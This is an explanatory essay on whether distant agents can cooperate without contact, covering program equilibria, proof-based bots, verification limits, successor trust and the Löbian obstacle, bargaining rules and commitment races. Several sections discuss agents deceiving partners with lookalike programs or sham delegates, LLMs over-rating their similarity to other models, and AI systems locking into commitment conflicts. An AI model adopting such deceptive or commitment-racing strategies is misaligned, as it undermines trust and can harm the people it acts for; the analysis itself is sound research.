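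### From a population to a single encounter

A small advantage can grow in a population. Suppose that 1 per cent of programs are FairBots, the rest are DefectBots, and every program can read its opponent's code. FairBots get 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, so they average 0.02, while DefectBots average 0. FairBots therefore become more common, which raises their average further, until they replace the DefectBots.

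Two distant agents interact at most once. Neither learns its payoff, and no later generation copies the more successful program. If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, neither learning nor selection can move the agents from one to the other.

An agent might still be able to use the simulations to predict what sort of partner it has, if selection of this kind is common wherever agents can read each other's code. In 955 of the 1,000 populations with full transparency, the survivors were CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot. A partner from such a population would probably cooperate, but a CooperateBot would do so whatever the agent did. CooperateBots can make up at most two-thirds of a population in equilibrium, because DefectBot gets 3 from each of them and above that share would average more than the 2 that cooperators get.

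Selection among neighbours also favours programs based on how they treat opponents whose code they have read, so it does not determine how they would treat a partner they can only imagine.

### Cooperation from a single number

A single number can be enough for cooperation if it depends on the policies both players submit. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each player submits a policy that receives only a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

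In their main example, a policy is a threshold, and a player cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than its threshold. This difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. The table shows what happens, with the payoffs used here, if one player chooses a lower threshold while the other stays at 1.

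| Player's threshold | Player cooperates | Partner cooperates | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold lets the player defect more often, but it also makes the policies less alike, so the partner defects more often too. The player loses more from the partner's extra defections than it gains from its own, so the pair of thresholds is an equilibrium. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, with less cooperation, and so is mutual defection.

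If the measure of difference is chosen suitably, showing players a single number for how much their policies differ can support any outcome that gives both at least their minimax payoff, as full access to code can. More natural measures support fewer outcomes. Suppose that the measure treats both players alike, that it never rates a policy as closer to another policy than to its own copy, and that players learn nothing about the other policy from large differences. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff.

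It is less certain whether agents would find such an equilibrium. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma. When each network learned only the best reply to the other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate with similar policies. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation.

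If the mediator reports the same number whatever policies the players submit, the only equilibria are those of the original game. Distant agents are in this position because no mediator compares their policies or sends them a number.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that act on beliefs. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it likes without changing its opponent's belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, and random strategies are left aside, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

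To prove this, suppose that both players cooperate in an equilibrium, and that one of them then replaces its program with a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetected. By the same argument, that player defects in any equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but can always get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too. A civilisation that had its partner's complete and current code would therefore gain nothing from it in equilibrium if the partner could learn nothing in return.

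Testing a program on only some inputs doesn't solve the problem. A player can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on others, unless the program can't distinguish the tests from the real game.

Distant agents can never detect each other's deviations, because when one switches programs, the other's conclusions about it stay the same. The theorem therefore rules out cooperation between them, if Nash equilibrium is the right test.

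### When both agents would deviate

The proof replaces one player's program and keeps the other's the same. An acausal reasoner rejects this step. If the partner reasons as the agent does, the agent's decision to switch to a lookalike is evidence that the partner has probably decided to switch too, even though the partner doesn't detect the agent's switch.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) turns this idea into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its old strategy. The agents are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain from any change. At *b* = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 the agents treat each other as exact copies.

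In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose that both agents cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability *b* both would defect and get 0, and otherwise the agent would get 3 because its partner would still cooperate. Its expected payoff from defecting is 3(1 − *b*), which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation if *b* exceeds 1/3. If both agents defect and one considers cooperating, its expected payoff from cooperating is 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1, which is more than the 0 it gets from mutual defection if *b* exceeds 1/3.

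The threshold is the same as for acausal reasoning in general, because *b* is the link between the two choices. When *b* is above the threshold, mutual cooperation is the only symmetric equilibrium, whereas mutual defection is always a program equilibrium. Some other games have no equilibrium of this kind for certain values of *b* between 0 and 1.

The theorem still holds under this reply, which changes the question from what an agent can gain while its partner's choice stays fixed to what the agent should expect if it changes its mind. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist would defect at any value of *b*, and don't claim to settle which concept an ideal agent should use. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids that dispute, as program games do, because a player's choice of policy affects the input to the other player's policy.

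Even for an agent that accepts acausal reasoning, the reply covers only some deviations. It works best for the one used in the proof, switching to a lookalike. Any agent that understands the theorem can see the advantage of switching, so two similar reasoners are likely to face the same temptation and respond to it in the same way. A civilisation might instead change course because of a coup, a famine or a fault in its machines. Its partner is unlikely to have the same accident, so *b* is close to zero for such changes. The agent can include the risk of accidents in its estimate of whether the partner will cooperate, but its own resolve is not evidence that the partner will avoid them.

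Doubt about the partner's existence also still applies. If the partner exists with probability 0.5, *b* must exceed 2/3.

The agent then has to estimate *b*, and experiments with language models suggest how that estimate could go wrong. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times in each condition. The threshold for *b* in this game is 1/2. Without any information about similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. When the prompt included a similarity score for the two players, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated by somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that the other player's decision was outside its control, as a causal decision theorist would.

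The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. It made little difference whether the source was a test of moral reasoning, a personality test or a set of expert-level questions. Only two of the five treated scores based on dice rolls or coin tosses as noise, and even when such a score reached 100 per cent, one of them cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and the other about 67 per cent. A high score justifies cooperating only if it is evidence about what the other player will do.

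The models also tended to rate other models as similar to themselves. After reading another model's answers and reasoning, they gave high similarity scores on every test, including the expert-level questions, where their actual answers agreed much less often. Pairs given scores based on actual agreement on those questions had an average payoff of 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. Pairs given the models' own ratings averaged 1.62.

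The inflated scores helped in that experiment because both players tended to act on them. But an agent that overestimates its similarity to a partner like GPT 5.4 mini gives something up by cooperating and gets nothing back. A distant agent is especially prone to this mistake because it cannot read any answers from its partner. It has to imagine how the partner reasons, and it can directly examine only its own reasoning.

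## What can be verified and what cannot

Suppose a civilisation proves in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that a certain program cooperates with its own program, and concludes that a distant partner has left some living planets wild. That conclusion depends on five claims, any of which can be true even if the next one in the table is false.

| Claim | What would establish it in contact | What would establish it without contact |
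|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | A mechanical check | The same check, after finding the proof alone |
| The formal statement describes the intended program | Comparing definitions and test results | Only the agent's own care in translating |
| The partner runs that program | Inspection, trusted hardware, or a delegate | Nothing better than a probability |
| The partner will go on running it | Repeated inspection | An argument about how it chooses its successors |
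| The partner has done its part | Looking | Nothing |

### Checking a proof

A mechanical check settles whether a proof follows the rules, provided the checker and the definitions are right. Readers of the Lean code behind *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* still have to trust Lean's kernel, three of its standard axioms, the existing mathematical logic library Foundation, and ten definitions that the researchers added. None of the theorems uses "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

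The ten definitions fix:

- the language and axioms of the proof system
- the length of a proof
- the formula for "has a proof of at most *k* symbols"
- the number that codes each program
- the expression that names a program inside a sentence
- the expression that names a formula inside a sentence
- the general form of the statements that programs search for
- the exact sentence that a given search looks for
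- the way a simulated program refers to the two players
- the action that each program takes

The kernel can't detect a definition that differs from what its author meant. For example, the result for bounded FairBot against CupodBot requires a proof to keep its length when the two action symbols are swapped, so Duclaux and colleagues count every symbol as 1. If they had counted printed characters and one action had a longer name, a swap could push a proof over the budget and the argument would fail. If they had counted only lines, infinitely many proofs could fit within a budget, and a search might never end. The kernel would check theorems using any of these definitions of length equally well.

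A distant agent is well placed to verify this first claim. It checks only proofs it found itself, so nobody else can give it a false one. It can guard against its own faults by repeating the check on machines of different designs.

### Matching the statement to the program

A theorem about FairBot is, strictly, a theorem about a number that codes FairBot and a formula that describes how programs run. In the Lean code, the formula counts a program as taking an action if the program produces that action with some amount of "fuel", a cap on how far it can run. When a program searches for a proof, the result under the formula depends only on whether a short enough proof exists. A real machine might run out of memory halfway through the search and defect, in which case the theorem would still be true but would no longer describe that machine.

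Agents in contact can find such mismatches by testing. Each runs its own translation of the other's program on some sample opponents and compares the results with those the other reports. A translation that confused cooperating with defecting would fail this test almost at once. Distant agents can't make this comparison, so such an error could go undetected even if every proof is correct.

An agent can also misread a correct result. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three statements that are easy to confuse:

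- No proof of at most *k* symbols shows that the partner cooperates.
- A proof of at most *k* symbols shows that the partner doesn't cooperate.
- A proof shows that no proof of at most *k* symbols establishes the partner's cooperation.

In a sound system, the second and third each imply the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. An agent that treated a failed search as proof of defection would be wrong about every partner whose cooperation takes longer to prove than the search allows.

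### Proofs that convince without a full reading

Checking a very long proof line by line can take a lot of computation. In the early 1990s, computer scientists found that anyone who has a proof can rewrite it in a redundant form, called a probabilistically checkable proof. However long the proof is, the checker reads only a fixed number of symbols, at random places. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, any text fails at least half the time, so the chance of it passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million. The writer must finish the text before learning which places the checker will read, because otherwise the writer could make only those places correct.

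A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An agent could use one to prove that its program cooperates without exposing the program to a rival that might search it for weaknesses.

For example, suppose the prover claims that it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It shuffles the three colours at random, colours the map and covers every country. The checker picks a border at random, and the prover uncovers the countries on either side. They then repeat this with a new shuffle. The checker sees only two different colours each time, and because of the shuffle, they reveal nothing about the rest of the colouring. But if no valid colouring exists, at least one border is always wrong. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating prover goes undetected with a probability of at most 0.99 in each round, and about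 1 in 500 million over 2,000 rounds. The claim that a statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols can be turned into a claim about colouring some larger map, so the method works for proofs in general.

Neither invention helps agents that have no contact. Sending a proof is useful because one agent does the long search and the other only has to check the result. Agents without contact must each do the search themselves, and an agent that has already found a proof doesn't need a faster way to check it.

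A distant agent can't gain anything by imagining a zero-knowledge exchange either. If the proof is about colouring a map, anyone can fake the record by picking the border first and then giving different colours to the two countries beside it. Because the record is so easy to fake, the exchange reveals nothing, and the record convinces only a checker that picked the borders itself.

### What the partner runs

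A proof that a sealed program cooperates doesn't show that its owner runs that program. Engineers address this with hardware attestation. A manufacturer builds a chip with a secret key that no other part of the device can read. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program the device loads and signs the fingerprint with the key. A partner verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and checks that the fingerprint matches the program it expects.

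The partner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature shows only that this chip loaded this program. An agent could answer every question with an untouched copy of the agreed program while a different program made its decisions.

Timing might replace the trusted manufacturer. In one proposal, Alice writes code that unpacks itself in 10 seconds on a particular processor but would take 20 seconds on the fastest machine able to imitate it. If Carol replies within 10.5 seconds, Alice can conclude that Carol has either the real processor or a better imitation than Alice thought possible. Distance weakens this test, because an imitation 5 light-seconds (about four times the distance from the Earth to the Moon) nearer than Alice believes would save 10 seconds on the signal's round trip, enough to hide its slower speed.

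In another approach, each agent writes a small delegate that is easy to reason about and submits it to a common arena. The delegates play a program game there, and the arena outputs only the verdict. Because the agents themselves are not examined, even an agent too complex for anyone to understand can take part, as long as its delegate is understandable.

A proof about a delegate shows what the delegate will agree to, but not whether the agent that sent it will comply. An agent could send a delegate that knows nothing of its real aims, collect the other side's concessions and then ignore the verdict. Supporters of delegates answer that this kind of cheating wastes gains that everyone wants, so agents have a reason to make their compliance believable. However, they would still need to find a way to do so.

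The agents could also jointly design a machine to carry out the verdict. To check that a partner builds the agreed machine, an agent could ask for 100 copies and choose 99 to take apart. If one copy were rigged, the agent would have a 1 in 100 chance of missing it.

All these methods need contact: a manufacturer's key, a timed reply, a common arena or a machine to take apart.

### Whether a large agent obeys its contract

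Distant agents could still share a delegate without anyone having to send it. The delegate is the contract, a small computation that each agent lets influence its actions.

A critic of the proposal objected that both sides may know exactly what the contract recommends, but there is no evidence that a huge and messy agent will do it. The agent may compute the contract, see that its partner will make a sacrifice, and keep everything for itself. In repeated dealings, an agent can check at each stage what the other has proposed or sent, but agents out of contact have no such stages.

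A defender replied that the contract only has to be right about the class of agents that give it influence, not about any particular agent. An agent estimating how many others comply should do so on the contract's behalf and set aside what it knows about its own situation, because the other followers can't coordinate on facts that only it knows.

As the reply says, no follower needs to be identified, but there must still be enough of them. If an agent has a link of 0.9 with true followers and none with everyone else, the contract is worth following only if true followers make up more than 37 per cent of potential partners, by the same arithmetic as for a partner that may not exist. Agents can reason about that share but can't observe it, and one that computes the contract and then ignores it leaves no trace that a distant partner could find.

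### Trusting a successor

A partner that runs the right program now may replace it later. Agents in contact can repeat their inspections, but across 50 light-years every result is 50 years old when it arrives. Agents too distant for contact have to predict how their partner will choose its successors.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines "tiling" as the process in which an agent builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. *Seeking Collaborators* treats the tiling problem as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

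Proof is an attractive basis for this trust because small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each replacement has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the cooperative program. The program then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 replacements. After about 1,100, the chance falls below 1/3, and even a partner that began as an exact copy is no longer worth helping. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve their successors by proof. Yudkowsky argues for this approach on the grounds that a proof adds no separate risk at each step if its axioms are true.

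Löb's theorem limits this approach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines one proof system as trusting another about φ if the first proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". Under this definition, Löb's theorem implies that a system trusts itself about φ only if it already proves φ.

For example, suppose a successor will press a button only if PA proves that pressing it is safe. Its designer also reasons in PA, and will build the successor only after proving that it will never do anything unsafe. The designer therefore has to prove "if PA proves that the button is safe, then it is safe". PA can prove this only if it also proves that the button is safe. The designer would have to settle the safety of every button in advance, but it wants a successor to handle cases it hasn't worked out. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

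Two FairBots benefit from Löb's theorem because a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas proving that a button is safe has no effect on whether it is.

An agent could avoid the obstacle by never replacing itself, which would make it easy for a distant partner to predict but unable to improve. Alternatively, it could build successors with weaker proof systems. An agent that uses PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) can trust PA proofs of claims such as "this switch never fails", if a calculation would reveal any failure. If the switch did fail, PA could prove it, so a PA proof that it never fails would make PA inconsistent. But the successor, which has only PA, can't approve another like itself. An agent that starts ten such steps above PA can approve only ten generations.

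Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this steady loss, but they describe the underlying puzzles as only partly addressed. Their methods apply to deterministic environments, including partly unknown ones, and they call their extension to environments that involve chance "very crude".

Other proposals change what counts as a reason to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that acts when it has proved some condition A. No consistent extension of its system would let it infer A, in general, from the fact that the extended system proves A. But its designer could program it to take the same action when it has proved only that A is provable. The machine then acts without concluding that A is true, though the designer still relies on the assumption that provable conditions are true when choosing the rule.

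The obstacle extends beyond machines that run on PA. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that it never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem either assumption leads to a contradiction. The paper offers two logics that avoid this problem, so a model of a distant partner's reasoning needn't have it.

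### Trust without certainty

An agent can also rely on something weaker than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses reasoners that form estimates from heuristic arguments and revise those estimates when they find better arguments. It suggests that such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for an engineer who can check again when the period ends, but it is less useful to a partner that must make predictions spanning a million years without checking.

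In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent. This definition doesn't mention proof. They sketch theorems for updateless agents, which choose the policy that looked best before they learned anything. An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on how it behaves.

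The proof is that any plan that includes a self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some plan without one, so it can't bring a higher payoff. But an agent that has fixed all its actions in advance isn't really trusting anybody. A more realistic theorem would satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

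Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with a probability above 2/3, it presses red, and so may end with $5 instead of $10. The first version of the theorem, which says that such an agent wouldn't modify itself, assumes that the agent doesn't fall into traps like this one. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

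The condition that payoffs depend only on behaviour can also fail when another agent reads the code. CliqueBot would defect against a partner whose code had an added space, even if the partner's behaviour stayed the same.

These results can still help a distant agent judge which partners are likely to keep their decision theory. Demski and colleagues note that causal decision theory recommends its own replacement in cases like Newcomb's problem, because an agent that expects a predictor to examine it would rather be the kind of agent that takes one box. An agent whose decision theory recommends keeping that theory has one less reason to change. A fault or a coup could still change it, and no theorem about its preferences can rule that out.

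*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that agents that trust their future selves without good reason can put off a task forever, because they can always do it later. For example, a civilisation could sincerely intend to leave planets wild but never begin, because each generation trusts the next to do so. The paper adds that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

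### Whether the partner has done its part

Agents in contact can look at each other's planets, though sometimes only one of them can do so. Oesterheld points out that if one agent observes the other's behaviour, only the observed agent needs a model of its partner.

A participant in an online discussion of acausal trade suggested that two agents might trade by observing each other at different times. A young agent, still simple enough for others to read, commits to becoming a certain kind of agent. A more advanced agent sees this commitment and does its part. Once the young agent has grown, it sees what the other did and does its own part in return. The weak point is that the commitment has to last until then. By that time, the agent that made it has already received everything it is going to get, so helping only lowers its payoff by 1. The plan also requires agents to commit early, when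 they know least.

An agent gains nothing by pretending to cooperate if neither agent can ever observe the other. Oesterheld contrasts this with ordinary cooperation, where the benefit comes from how others react, so an agent that can convincingly pretend to help can avoid the effort of helping. A distant agent's choice is evidence about similar agents' choices, so a half-hearted effort is evidence that theirs are half-hearted too. If helping at half strength halves both the sacrifice and the benefit, two half-hearted partners each get 1 instead of 2. An agent that doesn't accept this reasoning has no need to pretend either, because it can defect.

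### Could any observation settle the matter?

Oesterheld argues that superrationality can't be tested even among agents that meet. He draws on Yudkowsky's observation that rival decision theories predict the same consequences for the act an agent actually takes but differ on what would have followed from a different act, which nobody observes. If an agent cooperates with its copy and both get a payoff of 2, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so the agent could have got 3 by defecting.

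Experiments don't settle the dispute between causal and acausal reasoners. Suppose researchers run 1,000 pairs of copied programs, and half the pairs cooperate and get 2 each while the other half defect and get 0. Both sides would expect these figures. The researchers might then force one copy in a cooperating pair to defect, so that it gets 3. A causal theorist would take that as confirmation of their view. An acausal reasoner would answer that the forced move didn't come from the procedure the copies share, so it shows nothing about what happens when that procedure outputs defection.

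Observations can support or undermine the factual premises of acausal cooperation. Astronomers may learn whether the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations. Psychologists can measure how often people who reason alike about a dilemma also choose alike, which gives some evidence of how strongly the decisions of distant agents are correlated.

Civilisations within reach would be even better evidence. If a survey found many that had considered acausal cooperation and rejected it, an agent that still favoured cooperating would have to conclude that its reasoning is unusual and its choice reveals little about theirs. If most had quietly left planets wild, the agent would have some reason to expect the same from those beyond its view, though that alone wouldn't be a reason to help in return. Favours a civilisation did before it could expect to be observed would be the most informative,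 because it couldn't have done them for show.

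## Choosing among possible agreements

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the obvious agreement is for both agents to cooperate. But most dealings have several efficient outcomes, and the parties rank them differently. An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may then aim for the equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination of choices may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

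### Two provers and two deals

The Prisoner's Dilemma itself has this problem if agents can cooperate part of the time. The folk theorem allows both of these deals, and both are efficient:

| | Agent 1 cooperates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal 1** | Half the time | Always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Deal 2** | Always | Half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **No deal** | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

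Suppose that agent 1 does its part of deal 1 if PA proves that agent 2 will do its part of deal 1, and otherwise defects. Agent 2 has the same rule for deal 2. Agent 2 never does its part of deal 1, so PA, which is sound, can't prove that it does. Agent 1 therefore defects, and agent 2 defects for the same reason. Both get 0, although either deal would have given each at least 0.5. If both had used the rule for deal 1, PA would prove, by Löb's theorem, that both do their parts, just as it proves that two FairBots cooperate.

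Making both agents flexible doesn't help. Suppose each first looks for a proof about its preferred deal and, if it finds none, looks for a proof about the other deal. Swapping the agents and the deals turns one program into the other, so any argument that they settle on deal 1 becomes, with the names swapped, an equally good argument that they settle on deal 2. Since they can't do both, they defect.

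A stubborn agent can do better against a flexible one. Flexible agent 2 turns to deal 1 only after its search for a proof about deal 2 fails, and PA can't prove that such a search fails. But if stubborn agent 1 searches for proofs in PA+1, it can prove that agent 2 will turn to deal 1. They reach deal 1, and agent 1 gets 2.5.

### Focal points and fair divisions

The agents could avoid the problem of choosing among agreements if one stood out to both. Here full cooperation stands out because it looks the same from either side. Agents with different resources and aims can't rely on this symmetry.

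In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that also covers unequal parties. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. It stays the same if one party measures its payoffs in different units, which is useful for agents whose values have no common measure.

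Suppose two agents can divide 10 units of benefit in any way. If both get 0 without a deal, the Nash solution is 5 each, with a product of 25. If agent 1 would have 2 units without a deal, the solution is 6 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, because (6 − 2) × 4 = 16 is now the largest product. If agent 1 believes it would have 2 without a deal, but agent 2 believes agent 1 would have 0, then agent 1 demands 6 and agent 2 demands 5. Both have applied the rule correctly, but their demands add up to 11, which is more than the 10 units available.

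Distant agents have to work out the disagreement point from what they believe about each other's aims and resources, and neither can correct the other's mistakes. Even players who can talk and make binding commitments may fail to agree on this point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who does. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect the other to swerve, even if they don't.

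A shared disagreement point still isn't enough if the agents use different rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose agent 2 can use at most 5 of the 10 units, and both get 0 without a deal. Nash's rule still gives 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives agent 1 about 6.67 and agent 2 about 3.33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. If agent 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and agent 2 follows Nash, they demand about 11.67 units between them.

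### Making failure less costly

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that are sure to leave everyone at least as well off, however the parties would otherwise have played. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would happen without a deal.

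In the main example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and in either case can demand the desert or refrain. If both send armies and demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both refrain, each gets 1. If neither sends an army, the payoffs are the same, except that when both demand the desert there is no war and each gets 1. But a country that sends an army can invade one that doesn't, gaining 5 while the other loses 5, so both send armies.

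Each country leaves the decision to a commission whose choices it trusts but can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries tell their commissions to send no army and to treat a clash between leaders as though it were worth −3. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands as they would have in the original game. The countries now get 1 each in the case where they would have gone to war, and all other payoffs stay the same. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the matching one, because otherwise one of them could arm and invade.

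This also improves on what symmetry alone can achieve. In the only equilibrium that treats the countries alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1.

The proposal assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires the commissions to pursue the payoffs they are given, whereas an agent acting for itself can't simply decide to fear a harmless clash.

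Sauerberg and Oesterheld study players who do act for themselves. The players commit to real actions that depend on the result of a "token game", in which the moves are only words, and then play it. To have the same structure as the original game, the token game must rescale each player's payoffs by a fixed rule, multiplying them all by one positive number and adding a constant. Payoffs in an efficient outcome must stay the same, since nobody can improve them for both players. Deals 1 and 2 are both efficient, so the rule must preserve two different payoffs for each agent, 2.5 and 0.5. The only such rule changes nothing, so the payoff for failing to agree also stays at 0. Payments between players solve this problem in some games, but distant agents can't make a payment depend on the result of a game they never play together.

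Distant agents also can't verify each other's commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers safe Pareto improvements that need only commitments players can verify after the fact, but distant agents can't verify even these.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default, such as insisting on its favourite deal, and works out what the two defaults would lead to. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default.

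In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, they can renegotiate to slot 3, so that both owners get 1 instead of 0.

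A player loses nothing by adding renegotiation to its program, as long as other programs don't punish it. The programs either agree on an improvement or act as they would have without renegotiation. But the players still have to propose the same improvement, so a smaller version of the original coordination problem remains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program name a set of improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each owner in the meeting example. Agreeing to raise the other player's payoff only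 to its minimum doesn't reward that player for holding out. Players may still fail to agree on improvements above these minimums.

The guaranteed minimum is sometimes worthless. When two agents divide 10 units, giving everything to either agent is efficient, so each is guaranteed only 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee is −1, because one-sided cooperation is also efficient and gives the cooperator −1.

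Agents that search for proofs can also renegotiate. If the two stubborn agents consider only deals 1 and 2, the minimum is 0.5 each. They could reach this minimum with a fallback in which an agent that finds no proof about its preferred deal cooperates a quarter of the time, provided it can prove the other will do the same. If the fallback search uses PA, the agents still get 0, because PA can't prove that the other's first search fails. If it uses PA+1, the fallback succeeds by Löb's theorem.

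At a distance, this works only if both agents have thought of the same fallback and each correctly believes that the other has. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fall back loses 0.25. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's code exactly and check that it has the right form, and they leave weaker assumptions to later work.

### Commitment races

The stubborn agent's success against the flexible one suggests that agents benefit from fixing a demand early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent accepts the other's demand once it learns that the demand is fixed, since getting 0.5 is better than getting nothing. Every agent of this kind therefore gains by fixing its own demand before it learns about the other's.

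The standard illustration of committing first is a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. *The Commitment Races problem* adds that who is first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, and not necessarily on clock time. Careful thought can weaken an agent's position, because a distant agent that commits to a demand after little thought is easy to predict, and a partner that thinks for longer will foresee the demand and yield to it.

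The table lists agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second, assuming that two agents who both keep thinking will reach full cooperation.

| | Agent 2 keeps thinking | Agent 2 fixes its demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps thinking** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent 1 fixes its demand** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the choices are independent, an agent should fix its demand whenever the other is more than 50 per cent likely to keep thinking. If both fix their demands on this basis, both get 0. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anybody who asks for more than a fair share. One defines fairness by Nash's solution and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Distant agents can't fight a war, but they can lose everything they might have gained from a deal. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races might be a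 big problem.

Acausal reasoning reduces the temptation to stop thinking and fix a demand. Let *m* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Fixing the demand then yields 2.5(1 − *m*) on average, and continuing to think yields 2*m* + 0.5(1 − *m*). Thinking is better whenever *m* is above 1/2, so with these payoffs any positive link between the agents' choices is enough. But an agent has to think for a while to notice the link, and agents gain an advantage in the race by stopping before then.

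In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other agent before making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method stops a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

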